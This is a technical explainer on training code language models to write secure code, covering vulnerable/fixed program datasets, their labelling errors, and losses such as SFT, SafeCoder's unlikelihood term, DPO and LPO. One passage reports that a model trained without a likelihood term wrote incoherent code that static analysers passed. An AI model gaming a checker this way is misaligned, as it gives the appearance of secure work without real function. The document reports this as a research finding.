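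The last call has the same key size as the reference program, but its random numbers are the same every time, so anyone who reads the code can work out the key. The pair contains no information about this risk. A language model may well have learned about key sizes and random numbers in earlier training, in which case the pair might prompt it to apply a rule from that training. If it has not, one pair is not enough for it to learn the rule.

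The instruction also excludes some alternatives. GPT-4 wrote it after seeing two programs that use RSA, so it specifies an RSA key. A developer who wanted to sign login tokens might have asked only for a signing key. They could then have used an elliptic-curve method, which doesn't have the 1,024-bit option that should be avoided with RSA.

Most of SafeCoder's pairs are more complicated, but the two programs in each pair are still very similar. The programs average 367 tokens, of which about 33 (9%) are in the changed parts. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) describes a newer dataset, VulSpot, in which the median difference between a vulnerable function and its fixed version is two statements.

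This similarity is useful because if different people had written the two programs, a model might learn to associate one author's naming habits with security. But the fixed program also nearly always keeps the library, structure and algorithm of the vulnerable one. A programmer who fixes the database lookup that joins strings will probably add a placeholder and change nothing else, so the pair will include neither the ORM version nor the one that filters in Python.

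### Wrong labels and missing context

Datasets such as BigVul usually label a function as vulnerable if a security commit changed it. One such commit fixed a flaw in the compression library zstd, which could write past the end of a caller's buffer if the buffer was too small. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul lists all four as vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that only one of them had the flaw. The changes to the other three only added debugging messages, so pairs made from them would wrongly present added logging as a security fix.

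Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found in 2023 that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in the real-world datasets they examined were inaccurate (cited in Zhang and Chen). Risse and colleagues read 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39, 47 and 65 of them. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, was built with refined rules for labelling and removing duplicates.

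Zhang and Chen have since used Claude Opus 5.0 as an agent to check all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent rebuilt the project as it was before and after the fix, constructed an input meant to trigger the flaw, and ran both versions. It then judged whether the labelled function itself caused the flaw.

The agent confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. It tested another 22.3% without reaching a conclusion, and could not test the remaining 1.5%. If its decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Two authors reviewed a sample without seeing the agent's decisions, and supported at least 90% of them in every group. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of the functions both had judged. Risse and colleagues agreed with Croft and colleagues at the same rate.

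These error rates don't apply directly to SVEN, which manually inspected each pair, or to SafeCoder, which kept only commits that CodeQL confirmed. But SafeCoder confirms each commit as a whole and then makes a pair from every function the commit changed, so a small commit that repairs one function and tidies another could still produce a false pair.

Other errors arise because a function's security can depend on the code that calls it. Take this C function:

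```c
int read_item(const int *items, int i) {
    return items[i];
}
```

If every caller checks that `i` is within the array, `read_item` is safe. If one caller passes on a number from a user without checking it, an attacker can read other parts of the program's memory. A programmer can add the missing check in `read_item` or in the caller. If the check goes into the caller, `read_item` does not change, so the pair contains only the caller, with a new check before a call to a function that the learner can't see.

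This dependence seems to be normal in large C projects. Risse and colleagues judged that none of the 104 truly vulnerable functions in their BigVul and DiverseVul samples could be recognised as vulnerable in isolation. A program's context therefore belongs in *x*, as the MySQL server setting did, but a two-sentence instruction usually leaves it out.

Newer datasets include ratings of how reliable their labels are. *Beyond the Diff* assigns high confidence to a label if the commit changed only one function or if the CVE description names the function, and lower confidence if the commit changed several functions in the same file. The CleanVul dataset uses a language model to score each change from 0 to 4 on how likely it is to fix a vulnerability, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). These ratings can filter out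 changes to debugging messages, but they don't add the code of a missing caller.

### Synthetic programs

Because real fixes are rare and messy, several groups have generated their own. In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) began with 2,042 vulnerable programs that older models had written after seeing a few examples of each flaw. They gave GPT-4 each program along with CodeQL's description of the flaw, its line number and a hint, adapted from sources such as MITRE, about how to prevent it. GPT-4 had to explain the problem before rewriting the code. They paired the two versions only if CodeQL found nothing wrong with the new one, which gave them 1,776 pairs, or 87% of the original programs.

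In a smaller test on five CWEs, GPT-4 repaired 43% of the programs without a report, 63% with CodeQL's report, and 84% with the report and the hint. The pairs also include the `import` and `#include` lines that load libraries, which pairs from repositories often lack. These lines matter because a fix may need a library that the vulnerable program didn't use.

One of the repaired programs reads an integer and doubles it, which can overflow if the integer is too large. GPT-4 added a check on the integer's size. It also added a check that the program had read an integer at all, which is sensible but unrelated to overflow. Synthetic fixes, too, can therefore mix security changes with unrelated ones.

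Repairing programs by fixed rules takes even less work. In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) used hand-written text patterns to repair 37,540 vulnerable C files. One pattern finds a request for memory and inserts a line that returns early if the request fails. Of the repaired files, 33,975 passed CodeQL's checks. That is far more than any collection of real fixes described above, but the same few patterns produced all the repairs, so the dataset is much less varied than its size suggests.

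*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi et al., 2025) started from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses instead of existing programs. It prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1,560 vulnerable programs, covering 78 combinations of a CWE and a programming language. It kept only the 475 programs in which two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the flaw. The models then attempted five fixes for each program, and the analysers checked the results. This produced 856 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs for 25 CWEs.

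Because so many programs failed these checks, Li and colleagues also asked for secure programs directly. They collected 15,600 programs, covering 44 CWEs, that passed both analysers, but these have no vulnerable counterparts. Generating them cost about $224, or less than two cents per program.

Li and colleagues trained several small models on each dataset and compared two of them with SafeCoder's released versions. They tested the models on CWEval and their own CWEBench, which has 93 scenarios for 44 CWEs and uses CodeQL to assess security.

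| Training data | CodeLlama-7B, secure on CWEBench | CodeLlama-7B, Func-Sec@1 on CWEval | Mistral-7B, secure on CWEBench | Mistral-7B, Func-Sec@1 on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 60.4% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 64.4% | 22.9% | 61.3% | 17.9% |
| Secure-Instruct, secure programs only | 69.8% | 22.9% | 66.4% | 18.3% |

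Both models date from 2023 and score far below newer small models on CWEval, but the comparison between datasets is still informative. Much of Secure-Instruct's advantage on CWEBench seems to come from the size of its dataset. When Li and colleagues cut the secure programs to 865, CodeLlama-7B scored 61.9% and Mistral-7B 62.0%, less than two points above SafeCoder.

CWEBench may also favour Secure-Instruct, because CodeQL both selected its training programs and scored the results. CWEval uses security tests instead, so the gains there are better evidence. But a third model, CodeGen2-7B, barely improved on CWEval, scoring 7.4% before training on the secure programs and 7.5% after.

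### References and labels in synthetic data

Synthesis makes it much easier to cover a rare weakness. SafeCoder has 13 examples of out-of-bounds writes, while HexaCoder has 115, and Secure-Instruct can add a new CWE for a few dollars. But each training example in these datasets consists of an instruction and one secure program, with or without a vulnerable one. Even when Secure-Instruct keeps several fixes of the same program, it stores each in a separate pair, and the training format doesn't mark them as alternative answers to the same request.

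A few datasets come closer to showing alternative programs for the same task. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) describes CodeSec-Pairs. A model answers each prompt ten times and CodeQL labels every answer, so the secure and vulnerable answers to one prompt can differ in more than a couple of statements. For some weaknesses, however, the model rarely wrote vulnerable code, so the builders had to add pairs that matched a secure answer to one prompt with a vulnerable answer to another. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) uses a dataset with several secure completions for each scenario, but people had to write them.

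The labels in synthetic data are only as accurate as the tool that assigned them. CodeQL, as noted earlier, misses many insecure programs. If it misses a flaw in a repaired program, the dataset presents the flawed program as the correct answer. Requiring two analysers to agree that a program is vulnerable reduces false alarms, but it also excludes flaws that only one can detect. A program whose flaws both analysers miss still enters the dataset as secure.

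Li and colleagues checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed on CWEBench and found all of them secure. This supports CodeQL's verdicts, but they adapted many of the benchmark's scenarios from CodeQL's own examples, on which the tool would probably do well. A repair that deletes the risky feature could also pass, since the analysers don't test whether the program still works.

Checks on a dataset's format provide even less assurance. *SecureCode v2.0* (Thornton, 2025) presents 1,215 four-turn conversations covering 11 categories of vulnerability in 11 languages. In each, a developer asks for a feature and receives a vulnerable and a secure version, then asks a harder question and gets advice on running the code safely. Three language models wrote the programs, basing them on reported security incidents. An automatic validator checked things such as turn length and the format of CVE numbers,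 and every example eventually passed. Thornton also reports a review by security experts.

A later audit of the expanded collection, *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*, found 802 CVE numbers attached to the wrong vulnerability. The auditors also removed 28 of about 2,160 examples because the code or its label was defective. In seven of the web security examples, the "secure" version still contained the flaw it was supposed to fix. The code in another example was meant to remove passwords and other secrets from training data by measuring how random each piece of text looked, but the function that measured randomness always returned zero, so nothing was ever removed. Testing it on one known password would have exposed the mistake.

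## Training a model on the pairs

Even when every label in a dataset is correct, what a model learns depends on the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. The loss determines which programs become more likely, and it also affects the many programs that the dataset doesn't contain. Below, *y*⁺ is the secure program in a pair and *y*⁻ is the vulnerable one.

### Plain likelihood

The simplest method ignores *y*⁻ and fine-tunes the model on *y*⁺ alone. The loss for one pair is the negative log-likelihood from the first section:

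−log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) = −Σₜ log π(*y*⁺ₜ | *h*⁺ₜ)

Here *y*⁺ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *h*⁺ₜ is the request together with all the tokens of *y*⁺ before that position.

Only *y*⁺ appears in the formula. But probabilities add up to 1, so making *y*⁺ more likely has to make something else less likely. To see what, treat whole programs as single choices and suppose that the model ever writes only three programs for the database lookup. It gives probability 0.2 to the parameterised query, which is the reference, 0.4 to the ORM version, which is also secure, and 0.4 to string joining, which is not. It computes a score *z*ᵢ for each program and converts the scores into probabilities:

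πᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the reference is program 1, the loss is

−log π₁ = −*z*₁ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Its derivative is π₁ − 1 with respect to the reference's score, and πᵢ with respect to the score of any other program. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative. The three scores therefore change in proportion to

1 − 0.2 = +0.8, −0.4 and −0.4

Training pushes the ORM version down as hard as string joining, even though the ORM version is secure. The size of the push depends only on how likely the program already is, so if the model had given the ORM version a higher probability than string joining, training would have pushed the ORM version down harder.

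SFT still makes the model's answers to this one request safer. If a step changes the scores by exactly these amounts, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27, so the chance of an insecure program falls from 40% to 27%. Further steps reduce it towards zero. The developer needs only one good program, so they lose nothing if the model stops writing the ORM version here.

The harm comes from the effect on other requests. A real model has no separate score for each program. It uses the same parameters for every request, so a change made for one request affects others. Suppose the next developer wants to sort the users by whichever column a visitor picks. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so `ORDER BY %s` would sort by a fixed piece of text and leave the rows in no particular order. A secure program can check the visitor's choice against a list of permitted columns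 and then join it to the query. This resembles the string joining that training has just made less likely, and the placeholder that training favours doesn't work here.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, found some evidence of harm from SFT. They fine-tuned models on repaired C and C++ functions, then counted vulnerabilities in code for types of weakness missing from the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's count rose from 30 to 58, and from 106 to 140 in a test on Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. CodeLlama-7B's counts, however, fell from 64 to 50 and from 115 to 110. Fine-tuning also raised the Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a standard test of functional correctness, from about 52% to over 70%. Its vulnerability count may have risen because it wrote more complete programs, with more places for a flaw.

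### SVEN's contrastive loss

SVEN, the method that He and Vechev published with their 803 pairs in 2023, trains on both programs in each pair. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns two prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before the request. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the model. After training, a user who wants secure code keeps only the first prefix.

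Let π₊ be the model's probabilities with the secure prefix, π₋ those with the vulnerable prefix, and π₀ those of the original model. A mask *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens in the part of the program that the fix changed and 0 for all other tokens. For a secure program, SVEN has three losses:

L_LM = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log π₊(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

L_CT = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log [ π₊(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / (π₊(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) + π₋(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)) ]

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − *m*ₜ) KL(π₊(· | *h*ₜ) ‖ π₀(· | *h*ₜ))

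For a vulnerable program, the prefixes swap roles. The total loss is L_LM + *w*_CT L_CT + *w*_KL L_KL, where *w*_CT and *w*_KL set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first.

L_LM is the plain likelihood, limited to the changed tokens. L_CT is the contrastive loss, which compares the probability of the same token under the two prefixes. In the repair that adds a call to `escape`, suppose the token `escape` has a probability of 0.3 under the secure prefix and 0.1 under the vulnerable prefix. The fraction is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Training can increase it by raising the first probability or lowering the second. But probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.75, so the contrastive loss alone could leave `escape` rare under both prefixes. L_LM prevents this by raising the probability itself.

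The last loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), which sums over every possible next token *v* and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the unchanged parts of a program, it keeps the whole distribution close to the original model's. If the model was fairly likely to import a different library at some point, it should stay that way. This helps preserve the probability of some programs outside the pair, but only where the code did not change. At the changed tokens, L_LM lowers the probability of every alternative, including secure ones.

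He and Vechev tested the method on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters. They sampled 25 completions for each test scenario, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL. The share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3% with the secure prefix and fell to 36.8% with the vulnerable prefix. Functional correctness hardly changed, but they measured it on HumanEval, which has different tasks, so some of the programs counted as secure may not work.

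### SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss

SafeCoder, from He and colleagues, trains the model itself. It has one masked loss for each program in the pair:

L_sec = −Σₜ *m*⁺ₜ log π(*y*⁺ₜ | *h*⁺ₜ)

L_vul = −Σₜ *m*⁻ₜ log(1 − π(*y*⁻ₜ | *h*⁻ₜ))

The masks *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ mark the tokens that differ between the two programs. The second loss, an unlikelihood loss, is close to zero when the vulnerable token's probability is low and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

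For the three lookup programs, again treated as single choices, this adds −log(1 − π₃) to the loss, where program 3 is string joining. The derivative of π₃ is π₃(1 − π₃) with respect to its own score and −π₃πᵢ with respect to another program's score. Dividing by 1 − π₃, as the logarithm requires, and reversing the sign gives the changes that the new term produces:

- string joining: −π₃ = −0.4
- any other program: +πᵢπ₃/(1 − π₃), which is 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ +0.13 for the reference and 0.4 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ +0.27 for the ORM version

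| Program | Probability before | SFT | Unlikelihood term | Both | Probability after one step with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query (reference) | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.13 | +0.93 | 0.49 |
| Object-relational mapper (secure) | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.27 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| String joining (insecure) | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.17 |

With both terms, training treats the two alternatives differently. String joining falls much faster, while the ORM version loses only a little. But the protection fades as training succeeds. The total change in the ORM version's score is

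π₂(2π₃ − 1)/(1 − π₃)

which is positive only while string joining has a probability above one half. Once string joining is rare, the change is close to −π₂, the same as under SFT.

The extra +0.27 also doesn't depend on the ORM version being secure. If the second program had used hand-written escaping instead, with the same probability, every number in the table would be the same. The unlikelihood term moves probability from one bad program to all the others, good and bad.

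For SafeCoder, He et al. mixed the security pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would also train on other tasks. They repeated examples of rare weaknesses until each combination of weakness and language had at least 20 or 40. They tested six models, all from 2023, on 60 scenarios, sampling 100 programs for each scenario and using CodeQL to check them for one particular weakness. The original models wrote secure code 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning and 89% to 93% after SafeCoder. The SafeCoder models scored one to three points lower on HumanEval than models given only ordinary instruction tuning.

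These gains were mostly limited to the weaknesses in the training set. On scenarios for other weaknesses, the share of secure answers fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2. Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. The 90% result also depends on CodeQL both for choosing the training pairs and for scoring the answers.

### Why masking helps, and its limit

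In the RSA pair, only the key size differs, so the mask limits the likelihood loss to `2048`. Without the mask, nearly all of that loss would come from the import, the function's name and its arguments, none of which affect security.

Masks matter even more for the unlikelihood loss. The two programs share their opening tokens, so without masks the same token in the same place would appear in both losses. If its probability is *p*, the likelihood loss raises its score by 1 − *p*, and the unlikelihood loss lowers it by *p*. The net change is 1 − 2*p*, which is negative when *p* is above one half. Training would therefore lower the probability of good code that the model already wrote reliably.

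When He and colleagues trained models using SafeCoder without masks, the share of generated code that was secure fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. Keeping the masks but removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and 79.0% for Phi-2. Removing the masks did not lower HumanEval scores, perhaps because the ordinary instructions in the training mix preserved the model's other coding habits.

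However, a token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the masked loss teaches the model to write `2048` after this particular import, function header and `RSA.generate(bits=`. If the model uses a different library or runs `openssl` instead, it writes code that the pair doesn't cover. The mask also removes training on earlier choices, such as whether to use RSA at all, which sometimes matter more.

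Chen, Zhang and colleagues train on more alternatives than a pair contains. A language model marks the places in a secure program where a flaw could begin. The model being trained then writes its own continuations from those places and is trained to prefer the secure program to each of them. With this method, CodeLlama-7B's code passed CodeQL 75.8% of the time on 121 Python prompts, compared with 73.7% for SafeCoder and 57.0% for SFT. The continuations show many ways to go wrong, but they all begin with the opening of the secure program, so they don't show other secure ways to write it. The method also worked less well for flaws such as use after free, where a program uses memory it has already released, because the mistake and its effect can be far apart in the code.

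### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to prefer one answer to another. For a secure-coding pair, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The bracket measures how much more the secure program's log-probability has risen, relative to the frozen copy, than the vulnerable program's. The bracket is zero at the start of training, and the loss falls as the bracket grows.

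In the three-program example, log π₁ − log π₃ equals *z*₁ − *z*₃, because the sum over all programs cancels. The ORM version's score doesn't appear in the loss, so the first step changes the scores in proportion to +1, 0 and −1. If the reference's score rises by 0.8 and string joining's score falls by 0.8, the probabilities become 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18. The ORM version keeps almost all of its probability, which is a clear improvement on SFT.

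An insecure program outside the pair would keep its probability too. In a real model, where the probabilities of different programs depend on shared parameters, the loss can fall while both *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ lose probability, as long as *y*⁻ loses it faster. The lost probability then goes to programs that nobody has labelled.

SimPO is a variant that needs no frozen copy. It averages the log-probability over the length of each program, and requires the secure program to lead by a margin γ:

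−log σ( (β/|*y*⁺|) log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − (β/|*y*⁻|) log π(*y*⁻ | *x*) − γ )

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in *y*.

### Localised preference optimisation and DiSCo

Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, combined preference training with masks. They call the result localised preference optimisation (LPO). It replaces the comparison of whole programs with a comparison of the tokens that differ:

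Δ = (β/|*y*⁺|) Σₜ *m*⁺ₜ log π(*y*⁺ₜ | *h*⁺ₜ) − (β/|*y*⁻|) Σₜ *m*⁻ₜ log π(*y*⁻ₜ | *h*⁻ₜ)

L_LPO = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σₜ (1 − *m*⁺ₜ) log π(*y*⁺ₜ | *h*⁺ₜ)

The last part is a plain likelihood loss on the unchanged tokens of the secure program, with a weight α of 0.05. It keeps the model writing coherent code, but it also weakly restores the pressure against other ways of writing the unchanged code.

Saqib and colleagues used GPT-4o to write DiSCo, a training set of 9,987 Python examples covering 431 CWEs. They built the prompts from 534 documented security issues and 75 libraries that programmers often misuse. Each example has an instruction, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the flaw and its fix. At first, CodeQL or another analyser, Bandit, found problems in 37.4% of the "secure" programs. After GPT-4o revised the programs once using the analysers' reports, this fell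 to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began to write needlessly complicated code, and a model trained on that code did slightly worse on both security and functionality.

They first fine-tuned four models to write the explanation followed by the secure program and then applied DPO, SimPO or LPO. The table shows the share of programs written for the SecurityEval benchmark's prompts in which either analyser found any problem, so lower is better.

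| Training | Phi-2 | CodeLlama-7B | Mistral-7B | StarCoder2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.0% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.3% |
| SafeCoder | 50.9% | 51.7% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SFT on DiSCo | 29.3% | 31.1% | 27.4% | 31.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 27.5% | 29.9% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 28.8% | 32.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| SFT, then LPO | 20.9% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

DPO and SimPO improved security almost no further than SFT alone, while LPO roughly halved the share of insecure programs for three of the models. Saqib and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between the programs in a pair, which have little effect on a loss that covers every token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tokens before the first difference cancel out in DPO. The DPO and SimPO models also scored so close to the SFT models on functional tests that the extra training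 may barely have changed them, and other training settings might have worked better.

For StarCoder2, removing the likelihood loss on unchanged tokens further reduced the share of insecure code, to 8.0%, but the share of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. Saqib and colleagues found that a model can satisfy the preference by writing incoherent code in which the analysers find nothing. Even with the likelihood loss, Mistral-7B solved 28.7% of the problems after LPO, compared with 37.1% after SFT alone.

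LPO seemed to generalise better than SafeCoder to weaknesses absent from its training data. When Saqib and colleagues removed from DiSCo every weakness that appears in two of their benchmarks, 16.6% of StarCoder2's programs on SecurityEval were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on all of DiSCo and 56.3% before training. DiSCo's breadth probably helps, because many of the remaining weaknesses are closely related to the removed ones. As with SafeCoder, the same analysers refined the training programs and scored the results.

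### Pairs from the model's own errors

A pair from someone else's project may contain a mistake that the model would rarely make. If the model gives a vulnerable program a probability of 0.001, lowering that probability has almost no effect on what the model writes. *ProSec* (Xu, Su et al., 2024) therefore collects errors from the same model that it trains.

Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrite ordinary coding requests so that a particular weakness could arise in the answers. For example, a request for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string became a request for a web application that does the same and also displays the user's input, which creates a risk of cross-site scripting. The model being trained answered the new requests, and a static analyser flagged its insecure answers. The model then tried to fix those answers using the analyser's report.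 Xu and colleagues kept the fixes that passed the analyser and trained the model on them with SimPO, using each fix as the preferred program and the original answer as the rejected one.

ProSec compared SimPO training on its own pairs with SimPO training on SafeCoder's pairs, using 694 prompts from Meta's PurpleLlama benchmark. Phi-3-mini's share of vulnerable programs was 50.6% before training, 44.7% with SafeCoder's pairs and 33.5% with ProSec's. For CodeLlama-7B, the figures were 52.0%, 40.3% and 26.0%. Functional scores stayed about the same or rose. Because SimPO has no mask, these results show that preference training can improve security without one, even though SimPO had little effect on DiSCo.

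Part of ProSec's advantage comes from having seven times as much data as SafeCoder. In a smaller test, 33.1% of the programs Phi-3-mini generated were vulnerable after training on SafeCoder's pairs, compared with 25.0% after training on ProSec's. When Xu and colleagues cut ProSec's data to the size of SafeCoder's, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the difference remained.

ProSec also addresses fixes that the model applies to the wrong requests. In the web application, the fix passes the user's text through a function called `sanitize`. If that function appears only in preferred programs, the model may start to add it everywhere, including in programs that just print text to a terminal, where it would alter the output. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second kind of pair for the original, ordinary request. The preferred program is the model's normal answer, and the other is the fixed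 program from the web application. Training then penalises the fix for the ordinary request while still rewarding it for the web application.

These extra pairs were essential. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of them, the model solved only 12% to 15% of functional problems instead of about 43%, although the vulnerable share fell to about 6%.

In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues also tried skipping the fix and using as the preferred program any of the model's answers that passed the analyser. This raised the share of vulnerable programs from 27.8% to 33.7%. Their example of the problem is a request to list the files in a directory. An insecure program joins the user's text to a shell command. Another program passes the analyser only because it always lists a directory called `example`, so it does not show how to handle user input. The program they present as secure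 passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a string, so it would crash. ProSec checks its fixes for syntax and known weaknesses but does not run them, so a fix like this could enter the training data as a preferred answer.

### DeepGuard and task vectors

The evaluations described so far measured security separately from functional correctness. Two papers from 2026 report a joint score, the share of programs that pass unit tests and in which CodeQL finds no flaw. In both, models were trained on pairs like He and Vechev's and tested on scenarios from the CodeGuard+ benchmark.

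*DeepGuard* adds a small network that reads the model's internal activations in its last four layers and gives each token a security score between 0 and 1. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the average scores of the two programs in a pair, the security loss is

max(0, *d* − (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻))

which is zero once the secure program leads by the margin *d*. The total loss also includes the plain likelihood of the secure program and a KL term that keeps the model close to its original self. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, DeepGuard had a joint score of 80.76%, compared with 70.47% for SVEN and 69.59% for the original model.

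Much of this gain may come from an adjustment DeepGuard makes while the model writes, rather than from training on the pairs. DeepGuard adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token, based on how often the token appeared in secure and vulnerable training programs. On another model, Seed-Coder-8B, switching this off reduced the joint score from 80.71% to 61.47%, slightly below the original model's 61.76%.

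*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* uses the pairs to train two copies of a model, one to prefer the secure programs and one to prefer the vulnerable programs. A task vector is the difference between a trained copy's parameters and the original's. With *W* for the original parameters, τ₊ for the secure task vector and τ₋ for the vulnerable one, the final model is

*W* + τ₊ − 1.5 τ₋

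The paper compared the two vectors under different training losses. With SFT, 86% to 96% of the parameters moved in the same direction whether the copy trained on secure or vulnerable code. Most of what the copies learned was evidently common to both kinds of program, such as format and style. With LPO, the figure was 13% to 52%, so the vectors contained more of what distinguishes secure from vulnerable code. The final method therefore uses LPO.

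On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B this gave a joint score of 90.4%. The two papers also tested several of the same methods on that model:

| Method | Joint score in *DeepGuard* | Joint score in the task-vector paper |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.6% | 66.5% |
| SVEN | 70.5% | 75.8% |
| SafeCoder | 52.7% | 77.9% |
| DeepGuard | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Task vectors | not tested | 90.4% |

SafeCoder is 17 points worse than the original model in one paper and 11 points better in the task-vector paper. The latter phrased its prompts as instructions, which may suit SafeCoder better, but results this far apart are a reason not to read much into small differences between methods. Its tests on familiar weaknesses also have only 17 scenarios, so each scenario accounts for almost six points.

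The ranking of methods also varies by model. Task vectors had the highest score on five of the six models in that paper, and raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 60.0% to 96.0%. But on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B they reached only 68.2%, compared with 66.1% for the original model, 75.5% for SVEN and 79.3% for SafeCoder. On four weaknesses absent from the training pairs, task vectors improved all six models by 2 to 39 points.

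## Why one correct answer per task may not teach the rule

The calculation with three lookup programs showed that plain fine-tuning makes the secure ORM version less likely just because the dataset contains a different secure program. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) named this problem program aliasing. It arises because many different programs satisfy one specification, and training on a single reference penalises the others. They also ran an early experiment on how much it matters. More recently, several groups have worked out mathematically what a learner can conclude from one correct answer per question, and what it would need instead.

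### The Karel experiment

Karel is a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The robot can step forward, turn, and put down or pick up markers. Programs can contain loops and conditions but no variables. Bunel and colleagues specified each task by a few examples, each showing the grid before and after the program runs, and the model had to write a program that fits them all. Both of these programs fit the same example:

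```
def run():
    repeat(4):
        putMarker()
        move()
        turnLeft()

def run():
    while(noMarkersPresent):
        putMarker()
        move()
        turnLeft()
```

On an empty grid, each program takes the robot around a two-by-two square, leaves four markers and returns to the start. The `while` version stops there because the robot is back on its first marker. If the `repeat` version is the reference, likelihood training counts the `while` version as a mistake. The programs differ on some grids, though. For example, if the second square already holds a marker, the `while` version stops after one step. One example isn't enough to tell which behaviour the user wanted.

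Bunel and colleagues generated random programs and made six examples for each. The model saw five of them, and its program counted as correct only if it worked on all six. They compared two training objectives. With *R*ᵢ(*y*) = 1 if program *y* is correct for task *i* and 0 otherwise, these are:

maximum likelihood: maximise Σᵢ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

expected correctness: maximise Σᵢ Σ_y π(*y* | *x*ᵢ) *R*ᵢ(*y*)

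Maximum likelihood training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The inner sum in the formula for expected correctness is the total probability the model gives to correct programs, so a model that divides its probability between two correct programs scores as well as one that always writes the reference.

Nobody can compute that sum over all possible programs, so training has to approximate it. RL usually estimates it from a few programs drawn at random from the model. But after supervised training, a model often produces the same few programs repeatedly, so Bunel and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial programs side by side and keeps the most likely ones at each step. They rescaled the probabilities of the finished programs to add up to 1 and maximised expected correctness over that short list. In one variant, they rewarded the best of several programs drawn from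 the list, which encourages variety. In another, they also rewarded programs that finish quickly.

| Training | Correct (1 million training programs) | Identical to the reference | Correct (10,000 training programs) | Identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 71.91% | 39.94% | 12.58% | 8.93% |
| RL, random samples | 68.39% | 34.74% | 0% | 0% |
| RL, beam search | 75.72% | 8.21% | 25.28% | 17.63% |
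| RL, beam search and variety | 76.20% | 31.25% | 23.72% | 16.31% |
| RL, beam search, variety and speed | 77.12% | 32.17% | 24.24% | 16.63% |

With a million training programs, RL with beam search produced more correct programs than maximum likelihood, but far fewer of them matched the reference. Some of that drop probably occurred because the model's top answers were often the same program with useless moves added, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. When Bunel and colleagues encouraged variety, the share of exact matches went back up to 31% and correctness rose slightly.

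After likelihood training, the model still solved about 32% of the tasks with a program other than the reference. On the small dataset, RL with beam search doubled the share of correct programs, but it also doubled exact matches, so the gain can't come only from the freedom to depart from the reference. Running the model's own programs also gave it information that the 10,000 references did not contain.

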